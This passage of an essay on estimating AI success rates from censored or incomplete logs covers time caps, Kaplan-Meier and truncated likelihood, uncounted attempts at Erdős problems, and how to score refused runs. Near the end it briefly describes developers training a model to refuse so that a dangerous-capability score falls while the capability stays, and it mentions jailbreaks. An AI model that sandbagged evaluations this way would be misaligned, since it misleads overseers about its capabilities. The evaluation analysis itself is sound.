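Some evaluators report accuracy only among finished responses. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly within the cap. The first gives 25 wrong answers and leaves 5 questions unfinished, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and leaves 25 unfinished. Accuracy among finished responses is 74% for the first model and 93% for the second, even though both solved 70 questions. But the second model probably has more to gain from a larger cap, and the overall score of 70% doesn't show this difference.

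Jiang and colleagues found both patterns in real models. They ran ten model configurations ten times on each of 2,787 competition questions. The weaker configurations failed mostly by giving wrong answers. Several of the stronger ones wrote longer responses and more often failed by running out of tokens.

In all ten configurations that Jiang and colleagues tested, the chance that an unfinished response was about to finish correctly rose early and then declined, so the exponential curve, which assumes a constant rate, is wrong in detail. But letting the rates vary with the number of tokens reduced the prediction error on new questions by only 3%, so a constant rate may be good enough for predictions within the cap. Jiang and colleagues do not model anything beyond the cap.

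### Kaplan-Meier and the missing tail

An evaluator can also avoid assuming a curve. Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) describes an estimator that updates the survival probability at each success. The evaluator counts the attempts still running just before the success, then multiplies the current survival probability by the fraction of them that did not succeed at that moment. The calculation for the five attempts is as follows.

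| Hours | Still running | What happens | Factor | Estimated chance that D is greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One success | 4/5 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | One success | 3/4 | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | One success | 2/3 | 40% |
| 8 | 2 | Both stopped at the limit | none | 40% |

The estimated chance of success within 8 hours is 60%. Simple counting gives the same answer, three out of five, because every attempt had the same limit.

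The estimator becomes useful when attempts have different time limits. Suppose one of the two failed attempts had been given only 4 hours. Scoring it as a failure at 8 hours would still give 60%, and dropping it would give three out of four, or 75%. Kaplan-Meier counts it among the running attempts at 2 hours and leaves it out from 5 hours on. The factors become 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to a 27% estimated chance of not succeeding within 8 hours, so the estimated chance of success is 73%.

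This assumes that the stopped attempt had the same prospects as those still running at 4 hours. Kaplan and Meier usually assume that the time of the event is independent of when observation would have stopped, and they caution that in practice this "deserves careful scrutiny". The assumption fails if a supervisor halts runs that look hopeless.

The evaluator has no estimate beyond 8 hours, just as a seller can't use sales records to estimate demand above the largest stock. For a 40-hour budget, the evaluator can say only that the estimated chance of success is between 60% and 100%.

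The gamma update, by contrast, gives an estimate for any budget, but beyond the largest limit that estimate comes entirely from the assumed curve. Suppose a second evaluator uses a Weibull curve with k = 1/2, under which a run's chance of success per hour falls as the run continues. This evaluator chooses a prior that also gives a 69% chance of success within 8 hours, then updates it on the same five attempts.

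| Budget | Kaplan-Meier | Exponential curve | Weibull curve, k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20% | 38% | 46% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| 40 hours | No estimate | 97% | 82% |

The two curves nearly agree at the 8-hour limit, but at 40 hours the chance of failure is 3% under the exponential curve and 18% under the Weibull. More attempts with the same limit would show which curve fits better below 8 hours. The evaluator would still have to assume that the curve keeps the same shape beyond that.

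Every curve in the newsvendor family also implies that the model succeeds eventually, which is doubtful for hard tasks. A model that always succeeds, with a mean effort of 10 hours, would succeed within 8 hours on 55% of attempts. A model that can never solve a fifth of the tasks, and needs 6.7 hours on average for the rest, would do so on 56%. The five attempts are only 1.2 times as likely under the first model as under the second, so they are very weak evidence for it. With 40 hours, though, the first would succeed on 98% of attempts and the second on 80%.

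*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives an example of such a curve. Its evaluators recorded the outcome and token use of each run, then calculated the success rate at a range of simulated token budgets. On Intercode, a set of hacking exercises, one model passed a 50% success rate with 125,000 tokens. Nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and the report concludes that allowing 5 million gave almost no benefit. That conclusion is fair for these exercises between those two budgets, but it would be a mistake to extend it to larger budgets or harder tasks, since AISI's simulated network attack took its models at least 30 million tokens to complete.

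Inventory researchers have argued over the same choice for decades. According to Lugosi and colleagues, the standard criticism of assumed curves is that finding the best parameters helps little if the family is too narrow to describe real demand. They also report a proof by Huh and co-workers that a stocking rule based on Kaplan-Meier approaches the best possible performance as sales records grow, although this does not settle its worst-case behaviour. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* combines the two approaches to handle demand outside the newsvendor family, computing the Kaplan-Meier estimate and then picking the closest curve from a chosen family. It is sensible for an AI evaluator to rely on the log up to the largest limit and to report any figure beyond it with the curve that produced it, preferably alongside the figure from a rival curve.

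### How people judge censored records

Few people who read a log of attempts compute a posterior. Experiments on newspaper selling suggest that they will mistakenly treat limits somewhat like exact values, even when the log is complete and marks every case that hit a limit.

*Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (Feiler, 2012) describes a series of such experiments, much of it joint work with Tong and Larrick. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, which the three published in 2013, reports four studies. In one experiment, 108 undergraduates who had taken statistics saw 30 days of sales at a newspaper company, with each sold-out day marked. They knew that demand followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, and they had to estimate its mean, which was 575. They earned more for accurate estimates.

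| Share of demand distribution above the stock | Average estimate of mean demand (truth: 575) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 568 |
| 50% | 548 |
| 75% | 530 |

A simple statistical formula applied to the same 30 days gave estimates that did not differ significantly from the truth, so the data were sufficient for an accurate estimate. The students corrected in the right direction, but not far enough. When three-quarters of the demand distribution lay above the stock, average sales fall about 82 papers short of mean demand. The students' final estimates were 33 papers above the sales they had seen, which closed roughly two-fifths of the gap. They did not improve over the 30 days.

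Underestimating demand corresponds to underestimating the effort a model needs, so an evaluator with this bias would overrate the model. Feiler and his co-authors found that the bias grows with the share of censored observations, the spread of the underlying quantity, and variation in the limit. AI evaluations often have all three. The students' corrections were 17 papers larger when the stock was the same every day than when it varied, perhaps because repeated identical sales figures are easier to notice.

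In another experiment, 76 business students decided for themselves how many newspapers to stock, so their own decisions determined how much demand they saw. Those who saw only sales underestimated mean demand by 28 newspapers and stocked 31 too few. Those who also saw each day's demand were off by 4 in their estimates and 7 in their stock. Telling students the true mean at the start removed the effect of hidden demand.

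Rudi and Drake (2014), in *Observation Bias*, got a different result on that last point. They gave all their subjects a 90-minute lecture that covered unseen demand and told them the full distribution of demand, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400, so the subjects had nothing left to learn about it from sales. Over 50 rounds, the 269 students in the analysis still ordered less when they could not see unmet demand.

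| Product | Best order | Average order, demand visible | Average order, only sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low profit margin | 730 | 837 | 690 |
| High profit margin | 1,270 | 1,081 | 964 |

Rudi and Drake suggest that people give too much weight to what they can easily recall, and only unsold papers give them an exact number to remember. The two experiments' results may differ because Feiler's sellers lost the same amount on an unsold paper as on a missed sale, so anyone who knew the mean could order it. Rudi and Drake's subjects had to work out how far from the mean to order without a formula. Their experiment also had at least 64 people in each group, compared with 19 in Feiler's, so it had a better chance of detecting an effect.

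The bias sometimes lowered costs. Students who saw full demand ordered too much of the low-margin product, and hiding part of the demand brought orders closer to the best level. This cut the average expected cost of mismatched stock from 1,993 to 1,801. With the high-margin product, students who saw full demand already ordered too little, and hiding part of the demand raised the cost from 2,231 to 2,603.

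Feiler also tested a case closer to safety testing. In a computer game, 39 undergraduates caught fish from a pond that held 23 red fish and one blue one. Each red fish earned 5 cents, but catching the blue fish ended the trip and forfeited its earnings. Players could stop at any point and keep what they had earned. Those who never learned when the blue fish would have come up later guessed that the pond held 19 fish, while those who did learn this guessed 25. On trips they chose to end, the uninformed players stopped after 9 casts on average, and the informed players after 12. Because the uninformed players stopped early, they didn't see how long some safe runs would have lasted, and they thought the pond was riskier than it was. A tester who counts how many responses a model gives before an unsafe one would make the same error by treating the end of every test as a failure, and would overestimate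 how dangerous the model is.

Feiler found one partial remedy. In an experiment with 147 business students, those who saw only sales underestimated mean demand by 38 papers. A group that also had to write down each day what they thought demand had been underestimated it by only 12.5 papers. That group then stocked 13 papers more than the true mean, which Feiler could not fully explain. Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018), in *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*, later developed a remedy meant to be easy to put into practice. The participants in these experiments were students, and most were judging newspaper sales, so the size of the bias may differ among people who read AI logs professionally. An evaluator with a complete log can count the successes, add up the hours and compute the posterior, which is better than guessing at each stopped run.

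## Estimating from reported successes alone

Some records list only successes but state the limit on each attempt. A success after d hours enters such a record only because d was no greater than q, so its likelihood is not f(d) but

f(d) / F(q),

which is the density at d divided by the chance of succeeding within the limit at all. Statisticians call this the truncated likelihood. In the earlier example of a thousand attempts, the true mean effort was 10 hours, the limit was 8, and an evaluator who dropped the failures arrived at 3.5 hours. The truncated likelihood, applied to the same 550 or so successes, gives an estimate centred on 10 hours, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 16.

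This is possible because the timing of the successes gives weak evidence about the failures. A fast model has most of its successes early and few near the 8-hour limit, while a slow model's successes are spread almost evenly over the whole period.

| Mean effort | Chance of success within 8 hours | Average time of the reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 80% | 3.0 hours |
| 10 hours | 55% | 3.5 hours |
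| 20 hours | 33% | 3.7 hours |
| 50 hours | 15% | 3.9 hours |
| Far longer | Near 0% | 4.0 hours |

Doubling the mean effort from 10 hours to 20 changes the average of the reported successes by only about 0.25 hours. With 100 attempts there are about 55 successes, and chance alone shifts their average by about 0.3 hours either way, so the effect is hard to detect.

The loss has an exact size. With k successes and every failure logged, the relative standard error of θ, the rate of success per hour, is 1/√k, or about 13% for 55 successes. Without the failures it is 1 / (θ√(kV)), where V is the variance of a reported success time:

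V = 1/θ² − q² · e^(−θq) / (1 − e^(−θq))².

Here V is 5.2 and the relative standard error is about 59%. The 45 missing lines contained about 95% of the information in the log. To bring the error back down to 13% using successes alone, the evaluator would need more than 1,900 attempts.

The method can barely work in small samples. Of the five attempts in the last section, three succeeded, after 2, 5 and 7 hours, and two failed at 8. The successes average 4.7 hours, which is later than the table predicts for any mean effort. The best-fitting curve is therefore one where the model almost never succeeds, and without the prior the estimated mean effort would be infinite.

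| Treatment of the two failures | Expected mean effort | 90% range | Success within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged as "more than 8 hours" | 10 hours | 4 to 20 hours | 60% |
| Absent, with the truncated likelihood | 14 hours | 3 to 39 hours | 59% |
| Absent and overlooked | 6 hours | 3 to 12 hours | 76% |

The range was 2 to 28 hours before any attempts, so the evaluator has learned very little from the three successes. This result is disappointing but correct. An evaluator who overlooks the unrecorded attempts gets a much narrower range, which the evidence doesn't justify.

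### The assumed curve does most of the work

Everything above assumes that effort follows an exponential curve. It could instead follow one of the Weibull curves, whose shape depends on a number k (here not the number of successes). For example, we can fit each curve to 55 reported successes that average 3.5 hours under an 8-hour limit, by matching that average.

| Assumed shape | Implied chance of success within 8 hours |
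|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | 11% |
| k = 0.9 | 38% |
| k = 1 (exponential) | 55% |
| k = 1.1 | 67% |
| k = 1.2 | 76% |

Fifty-five successes are far too few to tell these curves apart. An evaluator with the full log would not have to know which curve is correct, because 55 successes in 100 attempts is a 55% success rate under any of them.

More data would narrow down the shape, but there is one thing that no number of successes can reveal. Suppose a model can solve only a share s of the tasks, and its effort on those follows some curve G with density g. Then f(d) = s · g(d) and F(q) = s · G(q), and the truncated likelihood is

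s · g(d) / (s · G(q)) = g(d) / G(q).

The share of tasks a model can solve, s, cancels out of the truncated likelihood. Suppose one model can solve every task and another can solve one in ten, and each has a mean effort of 10 hours on the tasks it can solve. Their reported successes have exactly the same spread of times, even though the first model succeeds on 55% of attempts and the second on 5.5%. The truncated likelihood recovered the truth in the opening example only because the exponential curve assumes that s is 1, meaning that the model can solve every task with enough effort. That assumption is absurd for open mathematical problems, and I doubt anyone would make it knowingly.

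### When nobody counts the attempts

Most public announcements give neither the limits nor the number of attempts. Suppose a company makes n attempts, each with chance p of success, and reports only the k that succeed. If n follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for a count of independent events) with mean λ, then k follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp:

P(k) = e^(−λp) · (λp)^k / k!

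The expected number of successes depends only on the product of the two unknowns, the number of attempts and the success rate. Twenty attempts at a 45% success rate and 900 attempts at 1% both give nine successes on average, so nine reported successes are equally good evidence for either.

The evaluator's estimate of the success rate p therefore comes from their prior beliefs about the number of attempts n. Suppose they think 20, 200 and 2,000 attempts are equally likely, and spread their prior for p evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a rate between 0.1% and 1% is as probable as one between 1% and 10%. Averaged over that prior, the probability of exactly nine successes is the same for all three values of n. After seeing nine successes, the evaluator therefore still gives each value of n a probability of one third. The posterior for p has peaks near 45%, 4.5% and 0.45%, which are nine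 divided by each value of n, with a third of the probability around each peak.

A prior that is flat on p itself instead gives probabilities of 90% for 20 attempts, 9% for 200 and 1% for 2,000. This prior puts much of its weight on high success rates, and nine successes at a high rate imply few attempts. An evaluator who chose it because it looked neutral would get a flattering estimate of the model.

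Statisticians call this the problem of the binomial with unknown n. They usually study it with several counts that share the same n and p. The variance of the counts divided by their mean is then about 1 − p, and dividing the mean by p gives n. Olkin, Petkau and Zidek (1981), in *A Comparison of n Estimators for the Binomial Distribution*, showed that a small change in one count can greatly change this estimate. Matching the mean and variance of the counts 16, 18, 22, 25 and 27 gives an n of about 102. If the last count is 28, the estimate is about 195.

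Bayesian estimates are more stable, but with a single count they depend mostly on the prior. *Bayesian Estimation of the Binomial Parameter* (Draper and Guttman, 1971) treats every n up to a chosen maximum as equally likely. With nine successes and a flat prior on p, the median for n is about 100 if the maximum is 1,000 and about 300 if it is 10,000. *Inference for the Binomial N Parameter* (Raftery, 1988) places a prior on the product λp, the quantity the data can determine. With the same nine successes, the vague version of that prior gives even odds that n is 18 or more.

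A company's monthly announcements would not provide the several counts these methods need. If the number of attempts per month follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the successes equals their mean whatever the success probability p is, so the counts alone can't be used to estimate p.

### Nine Erdős problems, with and without the 353

Such announcements are common in mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture, writes that most of the evidence on what AI can do in research mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. He complains that failures go unannounced and lists other information that often stays undisclosed: the number of attempts (n), the computation spent (q), the amount of human help, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

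The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts at Erdős problems. In early 2026, the database showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with successes clustered among the easier problems.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's estimate that AI tools could solve 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. The database gives the same figure, but as a share of attempts rather than problems. Suppose one model always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both succeed on 1% of attempts, but after a hundred attempts at every problem, the first would have solved 1% of them and the second about 63%.

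The clearest count from the first half of 2026 comes from Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026), in which an agent resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements written in Lean. That is 2.5%, and with a flat prior the 90% range for the underlying rate is 1.5% to 4.4%.

Without the total of 353 attempts, "nine Erdős problems solved" would have been compatible with almost any success rate. Under Raftery's vague prior, nine successes alone give only a 2.5% probability that there were 353 or more attempts. A reader who relied on that prior would have found a success rate of about one half unsurprising.

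Even here, neither number is a count of separate problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. For some of the others, it settled only a part or a variant. The 353 statements also include parts and variants of the same problems, and they were the ones volunteers happened to have formalized.

An earlier DeepMind study screened 700 conjectures marked "open" in Bloom's database and reported 13 results. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, four were new solutions and nine were old ones that people had forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13/700 is not a rate of successful proof, because the numerator mixes proving with searching the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

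The numerator and denominator also have to come from the same procedure. OpenAI's release, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls a step towards "scientific transparency and openness", gives a count of about 4,000 problems behind its 372 results, so readers can calculate a success rate. But Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. They suspect that it took far more computation than the three-hour average. One result in 372 hardly changes the rate, but readers would be misled if they expected a result of that kind from three hours of computing.

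Counting only successful runs distorts cost estimates as well as success rates. *h1* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system, follows Tsoukalas and colleagues in calculating the cost of a problem from successful runs alone. All 16 runs on Erdős problem 125 ended in timeout errors, so its cost is undefined. A reader who averaged the published costs would therefore leave out the problem on which the system did worst. *Eureka* (2026), by contrast, includes every failed attempt in its figure of $0.17 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

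### A benchmark that counts every failure

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark with 68 conjectures and a $300 limit, was built to supply information the announcements lack. Bloom picked the conjectures from 652 open problems on his website, choosing only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models worked without network access or human guidance.

| Model | Conjectures resolved | Score |
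|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

These scores date from September 2026. If we treat the 68 conjectures as a sample of similar problems, a flat prior puts GPT-6 Astra's success rate between about 1% and 9% with 90% probability. For a model that resolved none, the rate is below about 4% with 95% probability. On these scores alone, there is an 88% probability that GPT-6 Astra has a higher rate than any given one of the other models, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

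GPT-6 Astra resolved conjecture 126 in all four attempts and conjecture 74 in all six, so luck had little to do with those two successes. It resolved three other conjectures, but only in some attempts. The 3% is therefore an average over conjectures of very different difficulty. A second run would probably resolve the same two conjectures. If every conjecture had a 3% chance of being resolved, a second run would probably resolve different ones.

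Counting the failures also raises the estimated cost of a solution. The two benchmark successes cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, because each attempt costs $300 and most fail. Across all their attempts, they spent over $220,000 to resolve five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

The score may still understate the model's mathematical knowledge. A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly when it must first prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. The 68 conjectures are also not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and Bloom says one new insight might settle all seven, though that would surprise him.

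A success rate applies only to the kind of problem it was measured on. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for a total of $36. A more elaborate system built on the same model answered nine for $1,888, and a system built on an open-weight model answered none. GPT-6 Astra's 70% on these problems and its 3% on a different kind are both fair scores, since both include its failures.

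### A list of problems is not a count of attempts

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. The 100 problems are presumably harder than most of Bloom's 68, so we need to explain why about a third of them were resolved when the best model solved 3% of Bloom's.

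Part of the answer is that the models improved between September and December. But the two figures also measure different things. The benchmark gives each model one attempt at a fixed price. The list counts a problem as resolved if anyone resolved it, with any model, any amount of human help and any number of attempts. If each attempt at a problem has chance s of succeeding, then after n attempts the chance that somebody has resolved it is

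1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Attempts per problem | Chance per attempt that gives 32% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

As with the uncounted successes, the data determine only the product of n and s, here about 0.39. The real n surely varies from problem to problem. Laboratories may have tried some of the famous problems thousands of times, and perhaps nobody has tried a strong model on some of the 68 that remain open.

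The list does have an advantage over a press release, because djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, not by whether AI had solved them. *Q* (2026), an August note on how far AI has sped up discovery, takes the same approach with older lists, such as those of Hilbert and Smale and Ben Green's 100 open problems. It found three problems solved with AI by that point in 2026, and calls the measure crude. Such lists are good evidence that mathematics is moving faster, but they show little about how often a model succeeds when someone gives it a problem.

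Unrecorded failures do not weaken the evidence from a genuine success. djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof would be equally valid if ten thousand earlier attempts had failed. If a task cannot be done, the probability of a genuine success is zero, so one success rules out that possibility however many other attempts fail. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's early contributions to research mathematics in this sense, as "an existence proof".

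A reported success has to be genuine, and people have to be right about what the model achieved. Quanta Magazine reports that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted what he and Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. The model had still produced an argument, but it had not solved an open problem.

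### How many hidden failures would change the conclusion?

Researchers in other fields have long worried about the "file drawer" of studies that found nothing and were never published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished made sense as long as retrieving one took more effort than repeating it. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed that readers who cannot see the unpublished studies calculate how many null results it would take to overturn the published finding, a check that also works for AI results.

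Suppose a record shows k successes and m failures, and someone concludes that the model succeeds at a rate of at least r. With h hidden failures the observed rate is k / (k + m + h), and it stays at or above r as long as

h ≤ k/r − k − m.

| Record | Conclusion | Hidden failures it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nine successes, attempts uncounted | Succeeds at least half the time | 9 |
| Nine successes, attempts uncounted | Succeeds at least 10% of the time | 81 |
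| Nine successes, attempts uncounted | Succeeds at least 1% of the time | 891 |
| 372 results from about 4,000 problems | Resolves at least 5% of such problems | 3,440 |
| Six successes in six attempts at number 74 | Succeeds at least half the time | 6 |
| One computer-checked proof | Can prove the theorem | Any number |

The evaluator then has to judge whether that many hidden failures are plausible. Eighty-one failed attempts at $300 each would cost about $24,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford, so nine announced successes don't show that a model solves at least 10% of Erdős problems. A rate of at least 1% is a safer conclusion, because Bloom's database lists only 652 open problems and 891 hidden failures would require repeated attempts at many of them. For OpenAI's release, the figure of 4,000 problems would have to omit nearly 4,000 more before the rate fell below 5%.

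Besides finding a break-even point, an evaluator can use Bayesian methods to calculate the probability that the success rate exceeds a threshold, given the number of hidden failures, h. With a flat prior and nine successes, the probability that the rate is at least 10% stays above 95% up to 46 hidden failures and drops to about one half at 86. If the evaluator has a distribution for h, perhaps based on what similar companies have disclosed, they can average this probability over it.

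The check works for effort as well as for rates. In the example with successes after 2, 5 and 7 hours, the expected mean effort is 6 hours if there were no failures, and each hidden failure at the 8-hour limit adds 2 hours. Two hidden failures raise it to 10 hours, the correct answer. Four raise it to 14 hours and lower the chance of success within 8 hours to just below one half. A buyer who needs the model to succeed more often than not should therefore ask whether there could have been four hidden failures.

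When people report some of their failures, it can be easier to guess what share they report than how many they leave out. Suppose the users of a forum post all nine of their successes and ten of their failures, for an apparent success rate of 47%. If they posted only one failure in ten, there were 100 failures and the true rate is 8%. For the model to succeed at least a quarter of the time, there can have been at most 27 failures, so users must have posted at least 37% of them.

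## Treating refused, blocked and disqualified runs

An evaluator who logs a model's refusals knows how many attempts took place, but not how the refused attempts would have gone. How to score them depends on the question the evaluator wants to answer, and three such questions are common.

- What does the model do as deployed? Customers get the refusals along with the answers, so a refused task is simply an unsolved one.
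- What could the model do if it tried? For this purpose a refusal is a missing result, because the model might have solved the task or failed it.
- What could the model do with its safeguards removed? This matters if someone might steal the model or find a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past its refusals. To answer it, the evaluator needs new runs on a version that doesn't refuse.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses the other 40.

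| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 40% |
| A fifth assumed solvable | 48% |
| Dropped | 67% |
| Scored as successes | 80% |

The deployed model's success rate is exactly 40%. The worst-case bounds on its success rate if it tried every task are 40% and 80%, which correspond to solving none or all of the refused tasks. Dropping the refusals gives 67%, which is correct only if the model would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the rest. To reach the 48% estimate, it would have had to solve 8 of the 40 refused tasks.

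A version of the model without safeguards could fall outside the bounds, because removing safeguards may also change how well it does the 60 tasks that the original model attempted.

### Turning the bounds into a posterior

More tests of the same kind will not bring the bounds closer together, because the distance between them is always the share of tasks refused. If the model solved 4,000 tasks out of 10,000, failed 2,000 and refused 4,000, the bounds would still be 40% and 80%.

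To get a posterior, the evaluator needs a prior for r, the rate at which the model would have solved the refused tasks. The overall success rate is then 0.40 + 0.40r. With a flat prior on r, the expected overall rate is 60%, with a 90% range of 42% to 78%. An evaluator who expects the refused tasks to be hard might choose a prior with density proportional to (1 − r)³, which has a mean of 0.2. The expected overall rate is then 48%, with a 90% range of 41% to 61%. The probability that the model could solve more than half of the tasks is 75% under the flat prior and 32% under the second. The evaluator can't use the log to choose between these priors, because the log contains no results for the refused tasks.

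It may be easier to compare the refused tasks with the attempted ones. The model solved the attempted tasks at odds of 2 to 1. Let k be the factor that turns those odds into the odds of solving a refused task.

| k | Success on refused tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1/8 | 20% | 48% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 89% | 76% |

A value below 1 means the model tends to refuse tasks it would have failed. The value can also be above 1, because a model may refuse a dangerous task when it can see how to do it and attempt a similar task when it can't.

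Running even a few of the refused tasks improves the estimate more than choosing k carefully. Suppose the evaluator picks ten of them at random and runs them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which solves two. Starting from the flat prior, the expected value of r falls to one quarter, so the expected overall rate is 50%, with a 90% range of 43% to 59%. That range is less than half as wide as before. This assumes that the substitute version is exactly as able as the original.

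*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, shows how much the treatment of missing results can change a finding. In one experiment, failed calls to the models left 28% of the results missing, and statistical checks suggested that the gaps were not random. Among the remaining results, an error measure fell by 72.9% between two test conditions. Counting missing results as wrong reduced the fall to 55.5%. Weighting each result by how likely it was to go missing left the fall at 72.9%, but such weights can correct only for factors recorded in the log. Allowing for a moderate link between going missing and being wrong put the fall between 12.3% and 77.8%.

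### Skipped questions in school tests

Psychologists who design ability tests have argued about this problem for decades, because students skip questions. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, compares the main treatments. They build on item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together:

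P(right answer) = Ψ(a(A − b)), where Ψ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here A is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The most general treatment, the Mislevy-Wu model, adds an equation for whether the student answers at all:

P(student answers) = Ψ(ξ − β − δx).

In this equation, ξ is the student's general willingness to answer, β is the question's tendency to be skipped, and x is 1 if the student would have been right and 0 if wrong. δ measures how much skipping depends on x, which is unobserved when the student skips.

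- Scoring skipped questions as wrong is correct if only students who would have been wrong skip them, which corresponds to a very negative δ.
- Ignoring skipped questions is correct if the gaps are ignorable, so that skipping depends only on the answers the student did give.
- The Holman-Glas model sets δ to zero and estimates willingness jointly with ability. Weak students may skip more often than strong ones, but whether a student skips a particular question doesn't depend on whether they knew that answer.
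- The Mislevy-Wu model estimates δ from the data. Since nobody sees the skipped answers, the estimate leans on the assumed curves.

For a given student and question, e^δ is the same quantity as k in the example of the 100 tasks. Robitzsch fitted the statistical model to the 2018 mathematics results of 167,092 students in 45 countries from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. The median δ was −2.61 for questions that required a written answer, which gives a k of about 1/14, and −0.48 for multiple-choice questions, which gives a k of about 0.62. If the AI model refused tasks in the way students skip written questions, its success rate if it tried would be about 45%. If it refused them in the way students skip multiple-choice questions, the rate would be about 62%. An AI model that refuses because of a task's subject may follow neither pattern.

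No treatment of missing answers is always safe. In simulations where 10% of answers were missing, scoring them as wrong lowered the average ability estimate by 0.14 standard deviations when δ was zero. When only wrong answers went missing, ignoring them raised the average estimate by 0.16, and the Holman-Glas model was almost as far off.

The choice of rule also affected PISA scores, which have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 across all the students.

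| Treatment of missing answers | Sweden | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| All scored as wrong | 491.8 | 505.2 |
| All ignored | 501.3 | 499.9 |
| Holman-Glas | 501.1 | 500.7 |
| Mislevy-Wu | 497.9 | 505.1 |

Swedish students left 12.7% of answers missing and Irish students 5.8%. When the analyst ignores missing answers, countries with more of them gain points, and because the scale's mean stays at 500, Ireland loses points. Across the 11 treatments of missing answers that Robitzsch reports in detail, Ireland ranked from 15th to 23rd. The gap between a country's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.0 points, more than twice the typical standard error from sampling students.

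Almost half of Sweden's missing answers came from questions at the end of the test that students never reached. These unreached questions resemble runs that hit a limit, while skipped questions resemble refusals. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, PISA scored both kinds as wrong until 2012. Since 2015 it has treated unreached questions as if the student had never been given them, but still scores skipped ones as wrong. In Robitzsch's reanalysis, ignoring only the unreached questions raises Sweden's score to 499.1.

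Some psychologists say that testers should never score a missing answer as wrong. Others reply that this is a choice of scoring rule, which data can't settle. The two sides may be answering different questions. Testers can count a skipped question as wrong if they are measuring what students did on the day, but they have to allow for skipped questions if they are measuring what students know.

Robitzsch favours the Mislevy-Wu model over Holman-Glas, partly because it fitted the data better. Some version of it fitted best in 44 of the 45 countries, and even scoring missing answers as wrong fitted better than Holman-Glas in 35. Robitzsch gives more weight to the objection that, under any rule that forgives omissions, a country could raise its score by telling students to skip questions they can't answer.

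AI developers could do the same. If the developer in the example trained its model to refuse the 20 tasks it fails, excluding refusals from the score would raise it from 67% to 100%. Developers can also have reason to want a low score, such as on a test of whether a model can help make weapons. If refusals counted as failures, they could lower that score by training the model to refuse more, without making it less capable.

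Item response models also help when different AI models refuse different tasks. They estimate each task's difficulty from the results of every AI model that attempted it, so one that refused only the easy tasks doesn't look weak. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which plain averages performed well when results were missing at random but very poorly when the gaps depended on difficulty. Item response estimates kept a correlation above 0.95 with the truth even when 70% of the results were missing, as long as every AI model had results on at least two tasks and every task had results from at least three AI models.

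The adjustment accounts for which tasks a model refused, but not for a tendency, among equally difficult tasks, to refuse those it would have failed or those it would have solved. It also can't replace missing results. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological skills relevant to security, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of one of the three tasks. The bounds for those models on that task run from 0% to 100%, and any narrower estimate comes entirely from other results.

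### Filters that refuse before the model does

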